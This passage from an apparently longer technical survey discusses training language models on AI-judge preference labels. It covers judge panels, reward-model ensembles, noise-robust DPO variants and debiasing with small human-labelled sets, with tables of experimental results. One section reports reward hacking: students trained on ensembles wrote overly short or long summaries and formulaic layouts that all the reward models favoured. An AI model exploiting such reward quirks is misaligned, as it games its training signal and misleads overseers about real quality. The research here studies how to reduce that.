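The table shows accuracy with six judges. "Fixed links" means the links between judges are the same for both answers, and "variable links" means they can differ.

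| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Ising, fixed links | Ising, variable links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

The last column probably doesn't apply to preference pairs. If developers randomly choose which answer to call A, swapping the names must swap the votes, so the links between judges can't depend on which answer is better. When votes are coded symmetrically, the $b_{jk}$ terms then drop out of the formula, leaving a weighted vote whose weights account for correlation between judges. The column for fixed links is therefore the better guide. It shows gains of three to six points over an ordinary weighted vote.

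### Why the results seem to conflict

These gains don't contradict Kohli's finding, because the main results for CARE and the Ising model are relative to votes, averages and similar methods, not to the best single judge. A method could beat a majority vote by several points and still do worse than that judge.

Kohli tested neither method but argues that no weighting can extract a third independent vote from about 2.2 effective votes. That claim is too strong, because the effective vote count describes an equal-weight average, not all the information in the votes. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 all the weight is also a weighting, and it raises accuracy on SNLI from 77.7% to 84.2%, closing 46% of the gap. The votes therefore contained useful information that the tested methods did not extract.

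No method can distinguish a bias that all the judges share from real quality using only the judges' scores. Afrin and Shihab prove this, and Ferrara and colleagues proved the same for labels. CARE separates the two only by assuming that quality is the strongest factor the judges share. If their shared preference for length were stronger, CARE's quality estimates would reflect length instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings, which adds information from outside the panel.

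Afrin and Shihab also compared CARE, a plain average and the best single judge. A very small model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five reward models scored them. The top-scoring solution was correct for 10.0% of problems with the plain average, 9.2% with CARE and 7.5% with the judge that had done best on separate data. None of these differences is statistically significant. Only about two in five problems had a correct solution among the 32, which made the test hard for any method. CARE also had fewer judges than in its own experiments.

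### Ensembles in trained students

The best evidence from experiments that train a student concerns ensembles of reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and reversed 25% of its labels. It then trained five small reward models, which differed only in their random seeds, on these labels. A 1.4-billion-parameter student learned through PPO from either one of the small reward models or all five.

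The researchers combined the five rewards by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With a small KL penalty of 0.01, taking the lowest reward and penalizing disagreement both prevented overoptimization without a noticeable loss of quality. Students trained on a single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which lowered their final gold score.

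The plain average offered less protection than the two cautious rules. When the researchers selected the best of up to 12,500 answers instead of training a student, the average still led to overoptimization on the noisy labels, while the cautious rules did not. A single reward model that greatly overrates an answer can raise the average but not the lowest score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained a T5 language model five times at each of three sizes and fine-tuned every copy five times as a reward model. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single reward models.

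Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Students rewarded for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those rewarded for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Students rewarded for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so combining their scores didn't help.

In both studies, the members of an ensemble learned from the same data. Combining them could correct individual members' mistakes in fitting the labels, but any bias in the labels affected them all. A panel of judges produces the labels, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about panels.

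No published experiment seems to have trained one student on a panel's labels and another on a single judge's labels for the same pairs. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one judge because querying several would have been slower and more expensive, and leaves panels to future work. Afrin and Shihab trained two groups of students with DPO, both on a panel's labels. One group used prompts on which the judges disagreed and the other used prompts chosen at random, but three training runs were too few to show a reliable difference.

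### Which errors a panel removes

Suppose that each judge's error is the sum of a part $c$ that all the judges share and a part $u_j$ of its own. If the judges' own parts are independent and equally variable, averaging $k$ judges gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average error})=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{k}$$

A panel reduces only the second term, which includes both random mistakes and biases peculiar to one judge.

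When judges' mistakes are random, using a fixed number of judgements to label more pairs is usually better than having several judges vote on each pair. By the earlier rule, nine pairs labelled once by a judge with a 20% flip rate are worth $9\times 0.6^2\approx 3.2$ correct labels. A majority vote of nine independent judges with that flip rate on one pair is right 98% of the time, but is worth less than one correct label. This assumes that new prompts and answers are easy to produce.

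A panel can reduce a bias that only one judge has, which collecting more pairs can't do. In the earlier formatting example, a reward bonus of 0.41 led the ideal student to format 96% of its answers when $\beta=0.1$, up from 30% before training. If only one judge on a panel of five gives that bonus, averaging the scores reduces it to 0.08 and the student formats 49%. If all five give it, averaging changes nothing and the student still formats 96%.

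One judge's outlying score can distort an average. If two judges score an answer 7 and 8 and a third refuses to evaluate it and gives it 1, the average is 5.3 but the median is 7. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) recommends averages that are less sensitive to such outliers. With 30% corruption, its panel of three models, with 38 billion parameters in total, outperformed a single judge with 675 billion. When the errors were normally distributed, the plain average was best.

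No rule for combining judges' labels removes a bias that all the judges share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the ideal student approaches the one that the true reward would produce. If the reward models share a bias, the ideal student approaches the one that their biased average would produce.

A majority vote can strengthen a shared bias. Suppose nine judges each pick the formatted answer over an equally good unformatted one 55% of the time, and their choices are otherwise independent. The majority then picks it 62% of the time, which raises the bonus for formatting from 0.20 to 0.50. Voting also widens the gaps that reflect real quality by a similar factor, so its effect on the student resembles that of a lower $\beta$. If the judges' votes were correlated, voting would strengthen the bias less.

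Disagreement within the panel doesn't reveal a shared bias either, because it depends only on the $u_j$ terms.

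## Can the training objective correct for the teacher's errors?

Filters and panels change the labels before training, but developers can also keep every label and change the loss so that the teacher's mistakes do less harm. For randomly flipped labels, this takes a small change to DPO if developers know the flip rate. Correcting a systematic bias requires information that the teacher's labels don't contain.

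### Adding or subtracting the reversed loss

Let $L(w,l)$ be the ordinary DPO loss on a pair and $L(l,w)$ the loss on the same pair with its label reversed. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l)+\varepsilon\,L(l,w)$$

Label smoothing is the soft-label loss with the same label, $1-\varepsilon$, for every pair. It discourages the student from memorising individual mistakes, but it doesn't correct for the preferences the teacher reversed. If the teacher reverses 20% of preferences, a true preference of 90% appears as 74% in the labels. Smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ then lowers the student's target to 64%, even further from the true 90%.

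Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead:

$$L_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l)-\varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why this works, let $L_+$ be the loss with the correct label and $L_-$ the loss with the wrong one. The teacher gives the correct label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the wrong one with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average rDPO loss is

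$$\begin{aligned}
&\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L_+-\varepsilon L_-\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L_--\varepsilon L_+\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}\\
&=\frac{\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\big]L_+}{1-2\varepsilon}\\
&=L_+
\end{aligned}$$

The wrong-label terms cancel, leaving the loss on clean data. But any single label can give a value far from this average. The variance for a pair is

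$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,(L_+-L_-)^2$$

The fraction in front is 0.44 at $\varepsilon=0.2$, 6 at 0.4 and about 25 at 0.45. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that leaving out the division by $1-2\varepsilon$ keeps the variance bounded, but this also shrinks the useful signal. For a simplified class of models, they prove that rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as DPO does on clean data. This is the same factor as in the earlier rule, so the correction doesn't recover the information that the flips destroyed.

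The researchers tested rDPO by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, which a sentiment classifier scored from 0 to 1. With 40% of labels flipped, the average score after 1,000 steps was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.99 for rDPO. The rDPO score matched that of DPO trained on clean labels. The task was easy because the researchers kept only pairs with clearly different scores, and "better" meant only "more positive".

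### Discounting surprising labels

Another approach gives less weight to labels to which the student assigns low probability. Let $s=\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)$ be the probability that the student's implicit rewards assign to a label. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces Dr. DPO, which multiplies each pair's update by a weight proportional to $s^{1/\beta'}$. Dr. DPO doesn't require a flip rate, but developers must choose $\beta'$, which is 1 by default. A smaller value reduces the weight of improbable labels more.

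Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss called UDPO. Apart from a constant, it equals

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,s+\varepsilon\,(1-s)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing the label after random flips if $s$ is the true preference. This loss, averaged over flips, differs from the clean loss, but the same value of $s$ minimizes both.

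The table shows how strongly each method pushes the student towards the chosen answer when $\varepsilon=0.2$. The Dr. DPO column assumes that $\beta'=1$ and that $s$ averages 50% across the dataset.

| Student's probability for the label | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 88% | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

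rDPO pushes harder than DPO on every pair, including the mislabelled ones, and relies on correct labels being in the majority. Dr. DPO and UDPO push most on pairs where the student is undecided. They rely on the student learning the right order early, so that flipped labels look improbable by the time it could memorise them. A correct label that the student finds surprising gets the same discount, so these methods could strengthen a consistent bias, as filters can.

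### Students trained on flipped labels

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on dialogue from HH-RLHF and on Reddit summaries, after flipping none, 20% or 40% of the human labels. The table shows each student's win rate against its own SFT version, as judged by GPT-5.

| Method | Dialogue: 0% | 20% | 40% | Summaries: 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
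| cDPO | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 61.0% | 57.0% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 89.3% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 80.3% | 69.3% |
| rDPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.5% | 77.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2% | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |

The corrected losses clearly held up better than DPO at 40% flips, while cDPO barely helped, as expected from the algebra. But correcting for flips can't explain all of the advantage, because IPO, which doesn't correct for them, beat DPO by 14 points on summaries with no added flips. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains to mistakes already in the datasets. The losses also differ in how far they move the student, which could matter as much.

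They also used UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, without flipping any labels. Llama 3.1 8B won 65.4% of comparisons after DPO, 72.1% after rDPO, 72.7% after IPO and 74.3% after UDPO. Qwen3 8B's win rates varied less, from 56.3% after DPO to 60.6% after UDPO.

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and measured how often its implicit reward ranked held-out pairs correctly. They also used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's answers with the dataset's chosen ones.

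| Method | Accuracy: 0% flips | 20% | 40% | Win rate: 0% flips | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 61.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO's win rate rose by five points after the researchers flipped 40% of the labels, although its accuracy fell. Extra labeling errors shouldn't improve a student's answers, so win-rate differences of that size may be due to chance. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain, because each new method did best overall in its own developers' tests.

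### When nobody knows the flip rate

In these experiments the researchers knew how many labels they had flipped. Developers using a real teacher have to guess a rate $\hat\varepsilon$. If A wins a share $\tilde p$ of the labels, both rDPO and UDPO aim for a preference of

$$\frac{\tilde p-\hat\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the true preference for a response is 90%, but the teacher flips 10% of its labels, so the observed preference is 82%. If the training objective assumes a 10% flip rate, it recovers the true 90%. If it assumes 20%, the corrected preference is 103%, which no finite reward gap can match, so the loss keeps pushing the student towards certainty.

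Wang and colleagues argue that overestimating the flip rate is harmless with UDPO, but their proof assumes that the better answer would always win without flips, which makes certainty the right target. If people split 70 to 30, assuming a 30% flip rate turns that split into certainty even when the data contain no flips. The labels don't show which case applies, because genuine disagreement and random error look the same.

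Flip rates also vary between pairs. If the flip rate is 5% for half the pairs and 35% for the other half, a true preference of 90% appears as 86% in the first half and 62% in the second. Correcting both for the average rate of 20% gives 110% and 70%.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates a separate rate for each pair. Its method, FA-DPO, uses the same loss as UDPO but predicts $\varepsilon$ with a small logistic model from the answers' lengths, their probabilities under the student and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between the student and this model. If the predicted rate exceeds 50%, the method treats the label as reversed.

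With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, Llama 3.1 8B trained with FA-DPO ranked 78.9% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 66.6% for the next-best method. It beat its SFT version 68.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the next-best method. But the researchers had chosen which labels to flip using a logistic model with the same kinds of input as FA-DPO's own, which made the flips unusually easy to predict. On the original UltraFeedback labels, Pythia 1B's accuracy was 73.1% with FA-DPO and 68.2% with DPO, but the win rates were nearly equal, at 66.9% and 67.0%.

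FA-DPO also can't represent a simple preference for longer answers. Its inputs include how much the lengths differ, but not whether the judge chose the longer one. A judge that always picks the longer answer is right on some pairs and wrong on others, and FA-DPO would predict the same flip rate for both kinds of pair if they were otherwise alike.

### Why reweighting can't find a shared bias

Ferrara and colleagues proved that labels alone can't separate a shared bias from real quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts and found that even 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about how much of a judge's preference came from quality and how much from presentation.

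A method that reports a "debiased" score from such labels must therefore assume how the bias relates to quality, and here the assumption was that length and quality are unrelated. The correction improved results on LLMBar, where superficially appealing answers are worse by design, but worsened results on two other datasets, where longer answers tended to be better.

Developers can supply the missing information by presenting the same content in a short version and a long one. Any preference between the two must then come from the presentation, but someone still has to decide whether people would share that preference. The researchers also found that ten or more trusted labels were enough to test whether a correction helped, with no wrong approvals in 6,000 decisions. Their experiments involved finding the best answers and did not train students.

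### Subtracting the difference from human labels

Xia and colleagues use a small set of human labels to correct the DPO loss. Their method, debiased DPO (DB-DPO), starts with $N$ pairs that only the judge has labelled and $n$ pairs that people have labelled. The judge then labels the human set too, so developers can compare the two losses on the same pairs:

$$L_{\text{DB}}=\frac1N\sum_{\text{AI set}}\ell(\text{AI label})-\frac1n\sum_{\text{human set}}w_i\,\big[\ell(\text{AI label})-\ell(\text{human label})\big]$$

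Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss for one pair, and $w_i$ adjusts for differences in how the two sets of answers were generated. The bracket is zero when the judge and the person agree, and subtracting it when they disagree pushes the student away from the judge's choice.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each pair has one formatted and one plain answer of equal quality, and that every $w_i$ is 1. The judge picks the formatted answer in 60% of 10,000 pairs. People label another 500 pairs and pick the formatted answer in 50% of them, while the judge again picks it in 60%. The judge and the people disagree on 100 of these 500 pairs. The judge picks the formatted answer in 75 of the 100, and the people pick it in the other 25.

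| Implicit reward gap in favour of formatting | Loss on AI labels | AI loss minus human loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.41 | 0.673 | −0.041 | 0.714 |

The AI labels alone favour a gap of 0.41. After the subtraction, the loss is lowest at zero, which matches people's preferences.

With 500 human labels, however, chance would typically shift the corrected preference by about two percentage points. By the earlier formula with $\beta=0.1$, an error of that size could move a student that originally formatted 30% of its answers to between 16% and 49%. That is still far better than the 96% it would reach without a correction.

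The judge also has to be fairly good for its labels to be worth including. Estimating people's preference from the 500 human labels alone would give a typical error of 2.2 points, only slightly worse than DB-DPO's error when the judge disagrees with people on 20% of pairs. If the judge disagreed on 30%, DB-DPO's error would be 2.5 points, and ignoring the judge would be more accurate.

### DB-DPO without people

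Xia and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, Reddit summaries and dialogue, using judges they had deliberately biased. The summary judge, for example, picked the longer summary whenever the two differed by more than 4.5 words. By default, 20% of the pairs had trusted labels, or about 1,000 for reviews, 2,950 for summaries and 2,500 for dialogue.

In the experiment, a sentiment classifier labelled the reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the summaries and dialogue, so none of these labels came from people. The same models then judged the students, with GPT-6 Luna as a second judge for the summaries and dialogue. The results therefore show whether the method can bring a student closer to a chosen model's preferences.

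| Task and evaluator | DPO on mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO on trusted labels only, for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, sentiment classifier | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

DB-DPO closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to a student trained entirely on trusted labels. The gain was uncertain for dialogue, where each win rate had a margin of error of 1.9 points. With trusted labels for only 5% of the summaries (about 740 pairs), DB-DPO gained 2.4 points according to Claude Haiku and 0.4 according to GPT-6 Luna.

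The reported comparisons do not include a student trained only on the small trusted set, and such a student might have done well. The summary judge agreed with the trusted labels only 63% of the time. Even if its mistakes were random, 14,764 such labels would be worth only about 1,000 correct ones under the $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ rule, far fewer than the 2,950 already available. Win rates also do not measure how much of the judge's preference for length remained in the student.

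A related method, DIPO, estimates the probability that people would prefer the student's answer to the reference model's, then subtracts the judge's average error from that estimate. It generates new answers throughout training. On summaries evaluated by Claude Haiku, DIPO had a win rate of 69.8%, compared with 65.6% for a comparable version of IPO, but there was no improvement when GPT-6 Luna was the evaluator. DIPO+, a version that gives the trusted labels extra weight, reached 75.8% with Claude Haiku and 72.2% with GPT-6 Luna. The researchers note that the extra weight also effectively halves $\beta$, so the correction may not explain the whole gain.

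### Unstable weights

The weight $w_i$ is the probability of generating both answers with the method used for the AI set, divided by the probability of generating them with the method used for the human set. If long answers are common in the AI set but rare in the human set, each human-labelled pair of long answers should count for more.

These ratios can become very large for long answers. If one generator is 2% more likely than the other to write each of 200 tokens, the ratio for that answer is about 52. A handful of pairs could then dominate the correction. If the judge's set contains kinds of answer that never appear in the human set, reweighting cannot make up for their absence.

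Xia and colleagues estimated the ratios with a classifier and limited them to between 0.8 and 1.25. That keeps training stable but leaves most of a large mismatch uncorrected. On summaries, DB-DPO's win rate was about half a point higher with the estimated weights than with every weight set to 1, a difference within the margin of error. Allowing a wider range of weights lowered the win rates of DIPO and DIPO+.

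### How many human labels can a judge save?

Statisticians use the same subtraction to measure a model's win rate, in a method called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) analyses a version that scales the judge's contribution by a factor $\lambda$. A poor judge gets a small $\lambda$, so the estimate relies mainly on human judgments. DB-DPO in effect fixes $\lambda$ at 1.

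Their formulas imply that, with unlimited AI labels and an ideal $\lambda$, the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For two evenly matched models, a judge that agrees with people on 80% of pairs has $\rho=0.6$, so it reduces the number of human labels needed by 36%. At 90% agreement, the reduction is 64%.

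Dorner and colleagues, cited in Kohli's study of nine judges, proved that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. This result concerns evaluation, and a student might still learn something useful from a judge that saves few labels in a test. But it suggests that there is a limit to how much a small set of human labels can correct a weak judge.

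Human labels have faults too, and DB-DPO moves the student towards whatever the people who labelled the small set prefer, including any bias towards length. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) found that one widely used source of human preferences produced much worse students than another, even after they matched the subject matter and removed duplicates. When they compared human and synthetic data at equal cost, synthetic data gave high win rates for $200 to $400. Human data needed roughly 100 times that budget to match it on helpfulness, and never matched it on summaries. Money for human labels may therefore be better spent on checking the judge than on the main training data.

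### Which pairs should people label?

People and models can share the work of labelling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports how often different labelling methods matched a set of human-verified labels. On pairs with a fairly clear answer, people working without language-model tools matched 81% of the labels. A model guided by human labels matched 87%, or 93% when it also received retrieved examples. On more subjective pairs, the figures were 76%, 77% and 84% respectively. The people who made the reference labels probably had model tools, which would favour the methods that combine people and models.

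Developers could also have people label only the pairs that the judge ranks with low confidence. Suppose a judge ranks 8,000 pairs with high confidence and gets 10% wrong, and ranks 2,000 with low confidence and gets 40% wrong. Each group contains 800 mistakes. If people label the 2,000 low-confidence pairs correctly, they fix all 800 mistakes in that group, while correctly labelling 2,000 randomly chosen pairs would fix about 320.

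That selection would bias DB-DPO's estimate, though, because the judge is wrong on 40% of the unsure pairs but only 16% of all pairs. Developers could instead send people half of the unsure pairs and 5% of the confident ones, 1,400 in all, and count each unsure pair twice and each confident pair 20 times. The large weights make the estimate noisier, but without some confident pairs, people would never see the mistakes of a judge that always confidently prefers the longer answer.
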